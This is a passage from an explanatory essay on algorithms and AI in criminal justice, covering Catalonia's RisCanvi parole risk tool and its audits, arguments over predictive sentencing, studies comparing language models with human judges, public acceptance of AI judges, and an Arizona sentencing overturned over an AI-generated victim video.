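RisCanvi ("risk change" in Catalan) has been in use since 2009. A team led by the psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo built it at the request of the Catalan government. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that staff interview each inmate every six months and enter their findings, and the program returns a risk level for five outcomes: violence against oneself, violence in prison, breaking the terms of a sentence (such as by not returning from leave), reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. The short version uses 10 factors and gives a low or high result. The full version, which staff always use for violent offenders, uses 43 factors and can also give a medium result. Staff and judges decide whether to release an inmate, with the score in the inmate's file, whereas SuperMAX released people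 when a computed probability was high enough.

The Catalan Justice Department commissioned an audit from a Barcelona data company, and Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) includes an example that makes the scoring easy to follow. To predict violence in prison, the short version adds up these points:

| Fact about the inmate | Points |
|---|---|
| Convicted, not awaiting trial | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 |
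| Behaviour problems in prison | 3 |
| Problem with drugs or alcohol | 3 |
| Lack of money | 2 |

In the example, five points make an inmate high risk. A convicted man with a history of violence and no money scores −3 + 3 + 2 = 2, which is low risk. If he also had a drug problem, he would score 5 and be high risk. An otherwise identical man with money would score 3 and stay at low risk, so in this case poverty alone makes the difference. The only immediate result is that the poor man gets the full assessment, and poor inmates may really be more violent. But somebody had to decide that it was fair to count poverty against them, and experts chose the two points in 2010.

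AlgorithmWatch also reports, citing a psychologist in the prison department, that the cut-offs vary with an inmate's sex, nationality and age. Whoever set them was choosing among the rows of the table about the two groups, whether or not they realized it.

### What the cut-offs cost

Dribia Data Research measured how well the full version did. It counted only a high result as a prediction that something would happen.

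| Outcome | Share of assessments followed by it | Labelled high risk when it did not happen | Not labelled high risk when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of a sentence | 0.6% | 24% | 56% |
| Violence against oneself | 1.6% | 12% | 51% |
| Violence in prison | 13% | 21% | 44% |
| Violent reoffending | 7% | 10% | 72% |
| Any reoffending | 30% | 6% | 81% |

(The shares in the second column cover both versions of the tool, so they are only approximate for the full one.)

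If 1,000 inmates leave prison and 68 return for a violent crime, at these rates RisCanvi will have labelled about 111 of the 1,000 as high risk, including 19 of the 68. About five in six people with the label will not return for violence. An outside researcher found much the same in older data, where more than four in five predictions of reoffending were wrong. Violent reoffending is uncommon, so even a fairly good test gives many false alarms, and these errors don't mean that the program is broken. A person with a one-in-six chance of returning for violence may still be much more dangerous than the average inmate. But a parole board misunderstands the label if it takes "high risk" to mean that someone will probably commit another violent crime.

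The figures for any reoffending involve a different choice, between fewer false alarms and fewer misses. The full version raises few false alarms but rates four in five reoffenders as low or medium risk. The short version labels 31% of non-reoffenders as high risk and misses 40% of reoffenders. In 1,000 inmates of whom 300 reoffend, the full version's rates would produce about 173 fewer false alarms and about 124 more misses than the short version's. Anyone who thinks that missing a reoffender is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the short version's rates. This is only an illustration, because the two versions cover partly different inmates, but no amount of data would settle how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

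Dribia found that no cut-off gives good results on every measure and advised against choosing one by algorithm alone. Andrés Pueyo told Desmarais that those in charge can change the system to release more people or fewer. At least one cut-off seems to have changed without much notice. The documents give 3.20 as the short version's cut-off for the risk of breaking the terms of a sentence, but Dribia found 0.97 in the running code. With that setting, the short version flagged none of the inmates who later broke their terms.

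Those figures are also the hardest to interpret. An inmate who is denied leave because of a high score has no chance to fail to return, so he appears in the records as a false alarm even if he would have run at the first opportunity. A score that affects decisions also affects the evidence for its own accuracy, so observing what people later do is a weaker test of the score than it seemed.

### How often staff disagree

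About a hundred "validators" review each result and can change it. Jordi Camps, an official in charge of rehabilitation, told AlgorithmWatch that their conclusion matches the program's in at least 95% of cases. *Automating (In)Justice*, a study by the auditing company Eticas, found changes in fewer than 5% of cases. Wisconsin's prison department expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS about 10% of the time, and the Malaysian judges departed from their program far more often.

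This looks like automation bias, but the rate alone can't prove it. If staff seldom have important information that the program lacks, they should seldom overrule it. To tell whether they rely on it too much, we would need to know whether they overrule it in the right cases. A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in the United States once created a natural test of this by showing workers some wrong scores. The workers mostly overrode these correctly, though they leaned slightly towards the tool when departing from it needed a supervisor's approval. Researchers could do a similar study in Catalonia by taking the inmates whose scores staff changed and comparing what the original scores predicted with what later happened. Gemma Galdon Clavell, the head of Eticas, told Desmarais that nobody measures how people handle the program's suggestions.

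Staff may also use their discretion earlier, when they rate the factors. Many of the 43 factors need an interviewer's opinion, so an interviewer who thinks an inmate is ready for leave could rate a doubtful factor in the inmate's favour and never have to overrule the result. This would explain how Eticas can complain both that people rarely change the results and that RisCanvi fails to reduce discretion. That would be worrying, because the judge would be given a human judgment that looked like a calculation.

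Professionals in focus groups for *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) could not imagine using a fully automated system. They valued software for training, consistency and double-checking difficult cases. Double-checking works only if people form a view before they see the score. Asking validators to write down their own rating first would be a simple way to ensure this, and would show how often they independently agree with the score.

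An inmate who thinks the score is wrong has little recourse. Spanish judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker, so the European rule against fully automated decisions doesn't apply. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that the rule has "a big hole" here. Judge Joe's court had much the same structure.

### Two audits and their verdicts

Eticas published its audit in 2024 without inside access. It interviewed inmates, lawyers and psychologists, and compared RisCanvi's factors with public data on about 3,600 people who left prison in 2015. It concluded that the tool was neither reliable nor fair, that inmates didn't know about it, and that many of the people who used it had no training in how it weighed its factors. Galdon Clavell was not neutral, since she had told El Periódico (2021) that RisCanvi could add to discrimination against the poor. But the interviews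 support a complaint that doesn't depend on statistics, which is that inmates can't contest a score they don't know about.

Andrés Pueyo replied that the algorithm had changed considerably since 2015. Dribia's report only partly supports this. In 2019, the program introduced new models for general reoffending and for breaking the terms of a sentence. But it still used the weights from 2010 for violent reoffending, which matters most to the public.

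Dribia saw the source code and the records of more than 220,000 assessments, and reached a milder verdict. It found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but the short version made more mistakes about foreigners' reoffending and underestimated the risk that women, foreigners and inmates under 30 would harm themselves. Dribia measured accuracy with the AUC, a standard measure of the chance that the program ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. Random guessing would score 0.5. The full version scored 0.65 for reoffending in general and 0.68 for violent reoffending, close to the 0.7 that Dribia cites for COMPAS. The Justice Department later told the newspaper Ara that the audit had found "a robust predictive capacity", though these scores are modest.

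The most troubling finding was that the software had no documentation and that any question or change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. The officials who answer for RisCanvi would have struggled to say exactly what it was doing, even though a public body commissioned it and experts chose many of its weights openly, which should have made it a good example of what Taylor calls public control. Dribia recommended publishing the code, checking accuracy and bias at least every six months, and replacing the models. It estimated that a modern program could identify 10 to 20 more of every hundred reoffenders with the same rate of false alarms.

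According to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025), other Spanish prisons use an older tool, a risk table that researchers developed from a study of nearly 1,500 inmates and described in a 1993 report.

### Should a forecast lengthen a sentence?

An inmate who loses his parole because of RisCanvi is still serving the term a court gave him, but Zilly's judge used a forecast to set the term itself. Castro and colleagues argue in the philosophy journal *Inquiry* that no plausible theory of punishment supports "predictive sentencing", which means giving people longer prison terms just because they are likely to reoffend. They object to it even if the forecast is accurate and unbiased, and whether a program or a judge makes it, but they don't object to risk scores in general.

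Castro and colleagues argue that a consequentialist could support longer terms only if they did more good than harm. They cite a 2017 review by David Roodman, whose best estimate was that additional imprisonment in the United States has no effect on crime. Longer terms deter few people, partly because many offenders give little weight to the distant future. They prevent some crime by keeping people in prison, but prison also makes some of those people more likely to offend after release, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

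A retributivist wants the punishment to fit the crime, and a tendency to reoffend doesn't make a past crime worse. Castro and colleagues imagine a driver, Hanlon, who is caught speeding and is likely to do it again. His tendency to speed didn't make that drive more dangerous. It doesn't make him more to blame for it either, since it might come from a brain lesion he doesn't know about. If it came from bad character, he might deserve worse treatment in some moral sense, but courts are supposed to punish people only for what they have done.

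Mixed theories such as Hart's have both problems. On theories that justify punishment as censure, the state would need the right to censure people merely for having a disposition. Castro and colleagues add that the extra months aren't legal punishment, because legal punishment responds to an offence and nobody has committed the offence these months are for.

The best reply combines two ideas. The first, which the criminologist Norval Morris made famous, is that an offender deserves a punishment within a range, not one exact sentence. Suppose a burglary deserves 24 to 30 months. A court that gives a low-risk burglar 24 months and a high-risk one 30 has not punished either of them more than he deserves. Both sentences are entirely for the burglary, and the forecast only determines where each falls within the range. John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem, in *Risk Assessment in Criminal Sentencing*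 (2016), similarly distinguish theories of sentencing that rely on risk from those that exclude it.

The second idea is that a court can use forecasts to redistribute prison time without adding to it. In an invented example, 100 low-risk burglars would each commit 0.1 crimes a year if free, and 100 high-risk burglars would each commit 0.6. If everyone gets 27 months, changing the sentences to 24 months for the low-risk group and 30 for the high-risk group allows 2.5 extra crimes and prevents 15. Roodman's estimate is of the average effect of more imprisonment, so it doesn't rule this out. If three months in prison did the same lasting damage to everyone, the damage avoided in one group would equal the damage added in the other. On these numbers, the proposal would fail only if prison harmed high-risk people considerably more than low-risk people. The American Bar Association, in a warning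 the Wisconsin court quoted, suggests the opposite, that low-risk offenders may become more dangerous when they are locked up with high-risk ones.

This reply seems to defeat the claim that predictive sentencing makes no sense on any plausible theory. It also exposes a problem with the definition, because calling 30 months a "lengthened" sentence assumes that the proper one was shorter. If a court starts at 30 months and takes six off for low risk, it hasn't lengthened either sentence, yet the two burglars still serve 24 and 30 months. Anyone who welcomed the low-risk report that kept Jode out of prison has to explain why the difference is acceptable when we call it a discount.

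Some retributivists would still reject the reply because they think equally serious crimes should receive equal sentences, and here two men who did the same thing serve different terms. On an expressive view, a longer sentence also expresses stronger condemnation, so the second man is wrongly condemned as if his burglary were worse. Even accurate forecasts would keep many people in prison for crimes they were never going to commit. The defender can say that these people deserved the time anyway, but that answer depends on the range of deserved sentences being justified, and Ryberg's doubts about whether retributivists can supply real figures apply to both ends of that range.

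Castro and colleagues would rather use the scores to decide who gets help. They cite a study of a behavioural therapy programme in which high-risk offenders who finished it reoffended half as often as those who hadn't taken part. People who finish a programme may already be more determined to change, so the therapy probably explains only part of the difference. But if the scores were used this way, someone wrongly rated high-risk would get therapy he didn't need, whereas Zilly's score added a year to his time in prison, by his judge's first calculation.

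## Experiments with AI judges and with the people they would judge

RisCanvi and COMPAS can only score people, but a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read the papers in a case and write a decision. Researchers have started giving these models cases that human judges have also decided and comparing the results. Others ask members of the public whether they would accept a machine as a judge, which measures perceived legitimacy rather than skill.

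### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for human judges. The appeal is based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judge receives the facts, each side's arguments, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's decision. The exercise varies whether the defendant is portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court followed precedent or departed from it.

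Sympathy for the defendant influenced the 31 US federal judges who had done the exercise, and precedent mattered less to them. GPT-4o's rulings were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy, as law students' had been.

The researchers tried to get more judge-like rulings by telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy, or by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but neither worked. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the chatbot Claude drafted and Posner and Saran (2025) lightly edited, the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

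Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, discussed the study in the *ABI Journal* in 2025 and quoted a columnist's remark that it reveals "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". Posner and Saran favour the second explanation. They argue that judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, and that GPT-4o is probably the worse judge because it decides cases the way students do.

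The argument from students is weak. Experienced drivers are better than learners, but learners may check their mirrors more often, and checking mirrors often doesn't make someone a bad driver. Experience may teach judges when a precedent should give way, or it may only teach them that they can follow their feelings without getting into trouble. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it records how the judges ruled and not whether their departures from precedent were justified. It is also small, with 31 judges spread over four versions of the appeal, or about eight per version.

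It tells us little about sentencing either. An appeal on a point of law is supposed to come out the same way for likeable and unlikeable defendants, but a sentence can properly depend on some of the things that make a defendant likeable. Courtney's judge gave him credit for his remorse and clean record. A machine that ignored the defendant's character could decide the appeal correctly and still choose the wrong sentence.

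### A road accident with a right answer

Posner and Saran tested a newer model, GPT-5, in a follow-up called *Silicon Formalism*. According to *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* on the legal blog Lawtee, the case involves a passenger hurt in a road accident while getting a lift from a friend, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. The study varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A standard leaves more room for judgment than a rule. For example, a rule might require the court always to apply the law of the place of the accident, while a standard might require it to use the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute.

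*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes a study that compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges' results were inconsistent and they occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

It is harder to see wisdom in these judges' departures, since misreading a fact helps nobody. But the case also suits a machine unusually well, because the question of which state's law applies to an accident often has a correct answer. In Wall's case, by contrast, the two courts could disagree about his sentence without either getting a fact wrong.

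Posner remains sceptical about AI judges, and in the lecture he described three obstacles. A model can produce plausible legal reasons, but they may not be what led to its decision. Courts also belong to a complicated set of institutions and respond to political and social pressure. Finally, models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which often differs from how judges really decide.

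The first and last of these are hard to reconcile. If published opinions hide why judges decided as they did, then human judges also give reasons that didn't produce their decisions. Posner has a better reason for preferring people in close cases. He wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A losing party can hold a judge responsible for her decision even if her written reasons are incomplete. This argument is close to Taylor's complaint about Judge Joe, and it would apply even to a model that never made a legal error.

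### Whoever writes the instructions

GPT-4o may have followed precedent partly because of what the researchers asked it to do. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. In each experiment, following the rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular case. People tended to balance the two, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

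Asking for reasons or supplying precedents barely changed the models' answers. Telling them to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they stayed far more rigid than people.

A legislature can tell a human judge to apply the law and still rely on her to notice when the result would be grossly unjust. Katz and Zamir's findings suggest it couldn't rely on these models in the same way. A short instruction would determine much of how the court punishes, and a contractor's engineer might write it. Changing "apply the law" to "do what is just" could alter thousands of sentences without a legislative vote. Taylor's demand for public control would therefore have to cover the instructions as well as the program.

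### Sentences in months and years

Models often agree with people even on questions that are partly about values. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable, and found that the answers generally matched. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and were less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

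*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) is the largest comparison of models with judges on sentencing. The researchers gave versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, that 123 retired judges also sentenced. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they used the judges' average as a stand-in. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The researchers suggest that a well-prompted model can sentence more accurately than a judge.

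Ryberg's objection to using judges' sentences as the standard applies here too. Suppose four judges sentence the same offender to 2, 4, 6 and 8 years. Their average is 5 years, and they miss it by 2 years on average. A program that always gives 6 years misses it by only 1. If the right sentence is 5 years, the program does better than the judges. If the right sentence is 2 years, because judges generally punish too much, the program is off by 4 years and the judges by 3 on average.

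In a pilot study of real cases, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) also found that models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were about as severe. The models' sentences varied little between runs or between models. These results make the models promising for spotting unusual sentences.

A much smaller test found less agreement between models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) asked five models to sentence someone who had stolen from patients, and changed only whether the thief was a doctor or a receptionist. In earlier research, people gave the higher-status offender about eight months more. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more, while the two ChatGPT 5 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both offenders nearly the same sentence. Claude Sonnet 4 returned no usable sentence length.

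The choice of model made a bigger difference than the thief's job. DeepSeek gave the receptionist an average of 2.08 years and Gemini gave 3.94, a gap of about 22 months. Liu averaged only ten answers per question, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, but they do suggest why a defendant might want to know which one the court uses.

### Dice, wording and the chance to speak

In 2006 Birte Englich and colleagues published experiments in which legal professionals sentenced a shoplifter after seeing a number that had nothing to do with the case. In one experiment, the participants rolled dice. Those who rolled a total of 3 gave an average sentence of 5.28 months, and those who rolled a 9 gave 7.81 months.

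Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, ran a similar experiment on Jev 1.13.0, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities for set options rather than text. They put a line about the total of two dice before a shoplifting case and collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12. The average sentence was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9, a difference of about nine days.

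Jev looks far steadier than the lawyers, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Jev's options ran only from three to nine months, so no dice total could change its sentence very much. Its confidence was also very low, averaging at most 17.6% for any dice total, on a scale where zero means the probabilities are as scattered as if they were spread evenly over all the options. An even spread would give an average of six months, and Jev's sentences were all fairly close to that. The dice may therefore have had little effect because the model barely favored any sentence for the shoplifter in the first place.

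Changes in wording could matter much more. One well-known puzzle asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because everyone it describes also fits the first. Jev got the original puzzle right in all 500 attempts and an adapted version wrong in all 500, and its confidence in the wrong answers averaged about 95%. A court that tested a model only on famous cases could greatly overestimate it.

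*JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models that grade other models' answers and found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning made the verdicts less consistent on all four tasks, none of which was a legal case.

Some kinds of sensitivity are desirable in a judge, who should change her mind when she hears a good argument. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out that a judge is bad if she never yields or if she always agrees with the most convincing advocate. To measure how persuadable models are, they took 15 appeals that had divided human judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and gave model judges arguments from stronger and weaker advocates. Earlier research they cite found that larger models and models that reason before answering are harder to persuade. Those models could be better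 judges or just more stubborn ones, and we could only find out by examining the quality of the arguments they resist.

Letting defendants speak doesn't always help them. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), 12 laypeople read 25 invented cases and chose a charge before and after seeing the defendant's statement. They leaned towards more serious charges afterwards, as did AI models acting as jurors. Twelve people are too few to show how juries behave. But Blythe's complaint in "Little Brother" would still stand if a better study found the same result, because he wanted a chance to answer the court even if his answer made things worse.

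Most of the models in these experiments are no longer their makers' best. Posner and Saran moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and most of the 2026 sentencing studies predate the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Newer models' answers may well change less when someone rewords a question or mentions dice.

### Would people accept a machine's judgment?

The best-known early evidence is *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), in which the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked leaving such decisions to machines, even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. The researchers tried several ways to reduce this aversion, such as limiting the machine to giving advice, but found it hard to eliminate.

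Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in two experiments that people considered court proceedings fairer before a human judge than before an AI judge (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, 2022). The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could interpret. It seemed to depend more on doubts that the AI would reach the right result and consider the case thoroughly than on doubts that the parties could have their say.

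Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish making a moral decision from checking that others follow existing moral rules. In four of their five experiments, people read about a company that used either an AI system or a human executive to check its ethical standards, then rated the company from 1 to 7, mostly on how willing they were to buy from it.

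| Participants | Company or product | AI checks | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259 adults online | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 396 Australian students | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 299 adults online | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 601 adults online | Athletic shoes | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| | Athletic shoes, after past misconduct by the checker | 3.49 | 3.19 |

People preferred the AI each time, although the differences in the experiment with 601 people were not statistically significant when the researchers analyzed each situation separately. In the bank experiment, participants also suspected the AI of ulterior motives less than they suspected the executive, with average ratings of 3.02 and 4.36.

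The researchers thought this suspicion explained the preference, so they predicted that the AI's lead would disappear if people learned that the checker, human or AI, had previously put profit before ethics. It didn't, as the last row of the table shows. They conclude that people find it hard to stop believing that humans are more self-interested than machines. That may be right, since participants still suspected the human more, but the test was meant to show that motives explain the preference, and it didn't show this.

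The fifth experiment compared the two roles directly. In it, 302 Americans rated whether an AI system called Evalu8 or a person called Everett would produce more ethical results at a clothing company. Half read that the company had adopted outside rules on the treatment of workers and needed someone to apply them. The others read that it had no such rules yet and needed someone to decide what they should be. On a slider from 0 for the human to 100 for the AI, the average rating was 46.9 for applying the rules and 34.5 for deciding them.

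People accepted the AI more readily as a checker, but on average they leaned towards the human in both roles. They also disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 38 for applying the rules and 35 for deciding them. It would have been about 29 if people had spread their answers evenly along the slider, so many must have answered near one end or the other.

In sentencing a driver like Courtney, taking a quarter off for a guilty plea is close to applying a rule, while deciding that his offence was too grave for a suspended sentence is close to making a moral decision. The experiment suggests that people would find it easier to leave the first to a machine. But the imaginary executives' bonuses depended on profit, whereas a judge earns nothing extra by sending someone to prison. So the AI's supposed lack of ulterior motives might count for less in court, unless people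 already suspected the judges of corruption or political bias. The participants also rated a company as outsiders, and someone facing prison might see the matter differently.

### What acceptance is worth

Neither public approval nor public aversion proves whether a judge has legitimate authority. A neighbour who locks someone in his cellar is a kidnapper even if everyone in the street approves. Many people once objected to women sitting as judges, but those women had the same authority as male judges.

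Imitating a judge well does not confer legitimacy. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that any person or computer can put words on a page, but a legitimate act of legal interpretation takes "something more".

 

How much weight surveys deserve depends on what makes an authority legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber studied legitimacy as something people believe in, and if legitimacy is only that belief, a survey measures it directly. But the belief explains why people obey a court and doesn't establish whether they should.

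If institutions are judged by their results, public acceptance of a court matters to some extent because it affects what the court can achieve. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey the law partly because they think the authorities treat them fairly. If witnesses stopped coming forward because they despised the AI judge, its accurate sentences would do less good. On this view, the evidence that matters is how people behave towards courts, which is hard to predict from their willingness to buy shoes.

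Consent theories, which go back to Locke, give surveys much less weight. Someone who tells a researcher that an AI judge seems acceptable hasn't agreed to obey one, and 302 survey respondents can't consent on a defendant's behalf. Surveys could still cast doubt on a claim of consent, for example if a government said that all its citizens had agreed to AI judges but a survey found that most were appalled by the idea.

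Democratic theories hold that people's opinions matter even when they are mistaken, because citizens are entitled to a say in how the state governs them. But citizens normally exercise that right through debate and elections, and a legislature may decide against the majority view. Britain's Parliament abolished hanging for murder while most of the public still supported it, and few people now think the abolition was illegitimate. Legislators can learn from a survey that they need to explain a decision to the public, but a survey can't authorise or forbid an AI court.

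Other philosophers, including John Rawls, tie legitimacy to what citizens could reasonably accept, so for them people's reasons matter more than the averages. If people reject AI judges only because they expect more mistakes, good evidence of accuracy should change their minds. In the fifth experiment, 52% of those who read about deciding the rules gave reasons about the special human character of moral decisions, compared with 33% of those who read about applying them. Evidence of accuracy wouldn't answer that objection, and these philosophers would have to decide whether it is reasonable. Véliz and Semler's dispute about feeling is relevant to that question.

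Public perception matters most directly in the expressive account. Feinberg thought that punishment condemns by convention, and a convention depends on what people take an act to mean. If nobody hears condemnation in a machine's sentence, the sentence may fail to condemn, even if it fits the crime. Participants in the acceptance experiments judged whether a machine would be fair, ethical or acceptable, not whether its sentence would express condemnation. Researchers could test this by showing people an identically worded sentence, attributed to either a judge or a program, and asking how wrong the court had declared the crime to be. They would need to repeat the experiment from time to time, because people who grew up with AI courts might hear condemnation where people today do not.

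## An AI likeness of a dead victim speaks at a sentencing

On 1 May 2025, Arizona judge Todd Lang was about to sentence Gabriel Horcasitas for killing Christopher Pelkey when Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother spoke to the court and expressed forgiveness. Lang chose the sentence himself and delegated nothing to a machine. But an appeal court decided in 2026 that the video had influenced him unfairly, and ordered a new sentencing.

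### What the judge heard

The two men met at a stoplight near Phoenix in November 2021. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, Pelkey, who was 37 and unarmed, got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's vehicle, and Horcasitas shot him. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), citing the appeal court's opinion, reports that a first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but its verdicts didn't stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

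Nine of Pelkey's relatives and friends spoke at the sentencing. His brother also read out a statement Pelkey had written, according to ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*. Then his sister, Stacey Wales, played the video, which mixed real footage of him with a synthetic version of his face and voice. She wrote the script without AI, Gault reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026).

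The likeness first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), it then said "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives" and added "I always have and I still do". It also claimed to be "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, unlike the man the courtroom had portrayed.

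Lang heard forgiveness in these lines, although they don't include the words "I forgive you". He said that he loved the AI, that it felt genuine, and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" fitted the character he had heard about that day. In remarks quoted in PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025), he told the family that they had demanded the maximum sentence themselves but had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". He added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

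He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. This was the standard term, and also the maximum because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors. They had asked for nine years, and the defence for seven. Lang also gave Horcasitas more than two years for endangering other people with a stray shot, but let him serve both terms at once. Prosecutors had wanted one after the other, so he would spend less time in prison than they had asked for, as his lawyer pointed out in Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. The judge therefore went further than the prosecution wanted only on the manslaughter charge, a limit that many reports left out.

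### Why the sentence fell

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence. Arizona gives victims' families a right to speak at sentencing, but the court said this doesn't override the defendant's right to due process. It also said that whatever a judge relies on must meet a minimum standard of reliability, and found that the synthetic parts didn't meet it, though the genuine footage did.

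In an earlier case, *State v. Rose*, a judge saw photographs of a murdered policeman's children at his grave, and a higher court thought they came close to the limit of what was allowed. The panel held that the Pelkey video "crossed that line". The photographs recorded something that had happened, whereas the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". It presented what a family believed a dead man would have said as though he had said it.

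The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, believed he would have said these things, and had kept to the spirit of the statement he left. Mealey's' *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales. Horcasitas's appeal lawyer, Kristen Reller, said that it never disclosed who had written the words. The panel's reasoning makes this dispute less important. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026), by the technology lawyer Evan Brown, explains that telling the court the video was artificial didn't fix the problem, because the video still presented Wales's statements as coming directly from Pelkey.

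Horcasitas's trial lawyer had not objected when Wales played the video. He told CNN, in an interview carried by KVIA, that he had no warning it would use AI. The family's lawyer had expected an objection. Without one, the appeal judges could intervene only for fundamental error, which here meant only if the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

Their decision seems most open to question here. They admitted that the record doesn't show exactly how the video affected the sentence, though they had "no question it played a role". A victim's forgiveness ought to help a defendant, but seeing the victim alive and kind could also hurt the defendant by making the death seem a greater loss. If the first effect was stronger, the video may have spared Horcasitas a harsher outcome, such as serving his two terms one after the other. The judges were surely right that the video affected Lang,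 but his remarks don't show whether it made him more lenient or harsher.

Prosecutors are taking the case to the Arizona Supreme Court, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026). If they lose, Lang will sentence Horcasitas again. Wales told Gault that she is ready to read the same script in her own voice.

### Who can forgive a killing?

The appeal court asked whether the video was reliable. A philosopher might first ask whether anyone but Pelkey could forgive Horcasitas for killing him, even someone who knew exactly what Pelkey would have said.

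In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan describes a general who sets his dogs on a boy in front of the boy's mother. Ivan says that she may forgive the general for her own suffering but has no right to forgive him for her son's. Jeffrie Murphy similarly held in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, that only the victims of a wrong have standing to forgive it.

One argument for this view rests on the connection between forgiveness and resentment, which Murphy drew following the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. If forgiving means overcoming our resentment at being wronged, nobody can do it for someone else, any more than they can get over his grief for him. Other philosophers compare forgiving to cancelling a debt. A wrongdoer owes his victim an apology and some attempt to make amends, and only the victim can release him from that debt. An executor can cancel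 a debt owed to a dead man's estate because the law transfers that power to her, but nothing similar gives a sister the power to forgive on her dead brother's behalf.

The theologian Abraham Joshua Heschel took the idea further with a story about a salesman on a train who bullied a shabby old man, then learned that he was a famous rabbi and begged his pardon. The rabbi refused, saying that the salesman had insulted a nobody and should ask the nobody for forgiveness. Heschel told the story in answer to a question from Simon Wiesenthal. When Wiesenthal was a prisoner of the Nazis, a dying SS man asked him, as a Jew, to forgive the murder of other Jews. Wiesenthal left the room without a word, and later asked a number of writers what they would have done.

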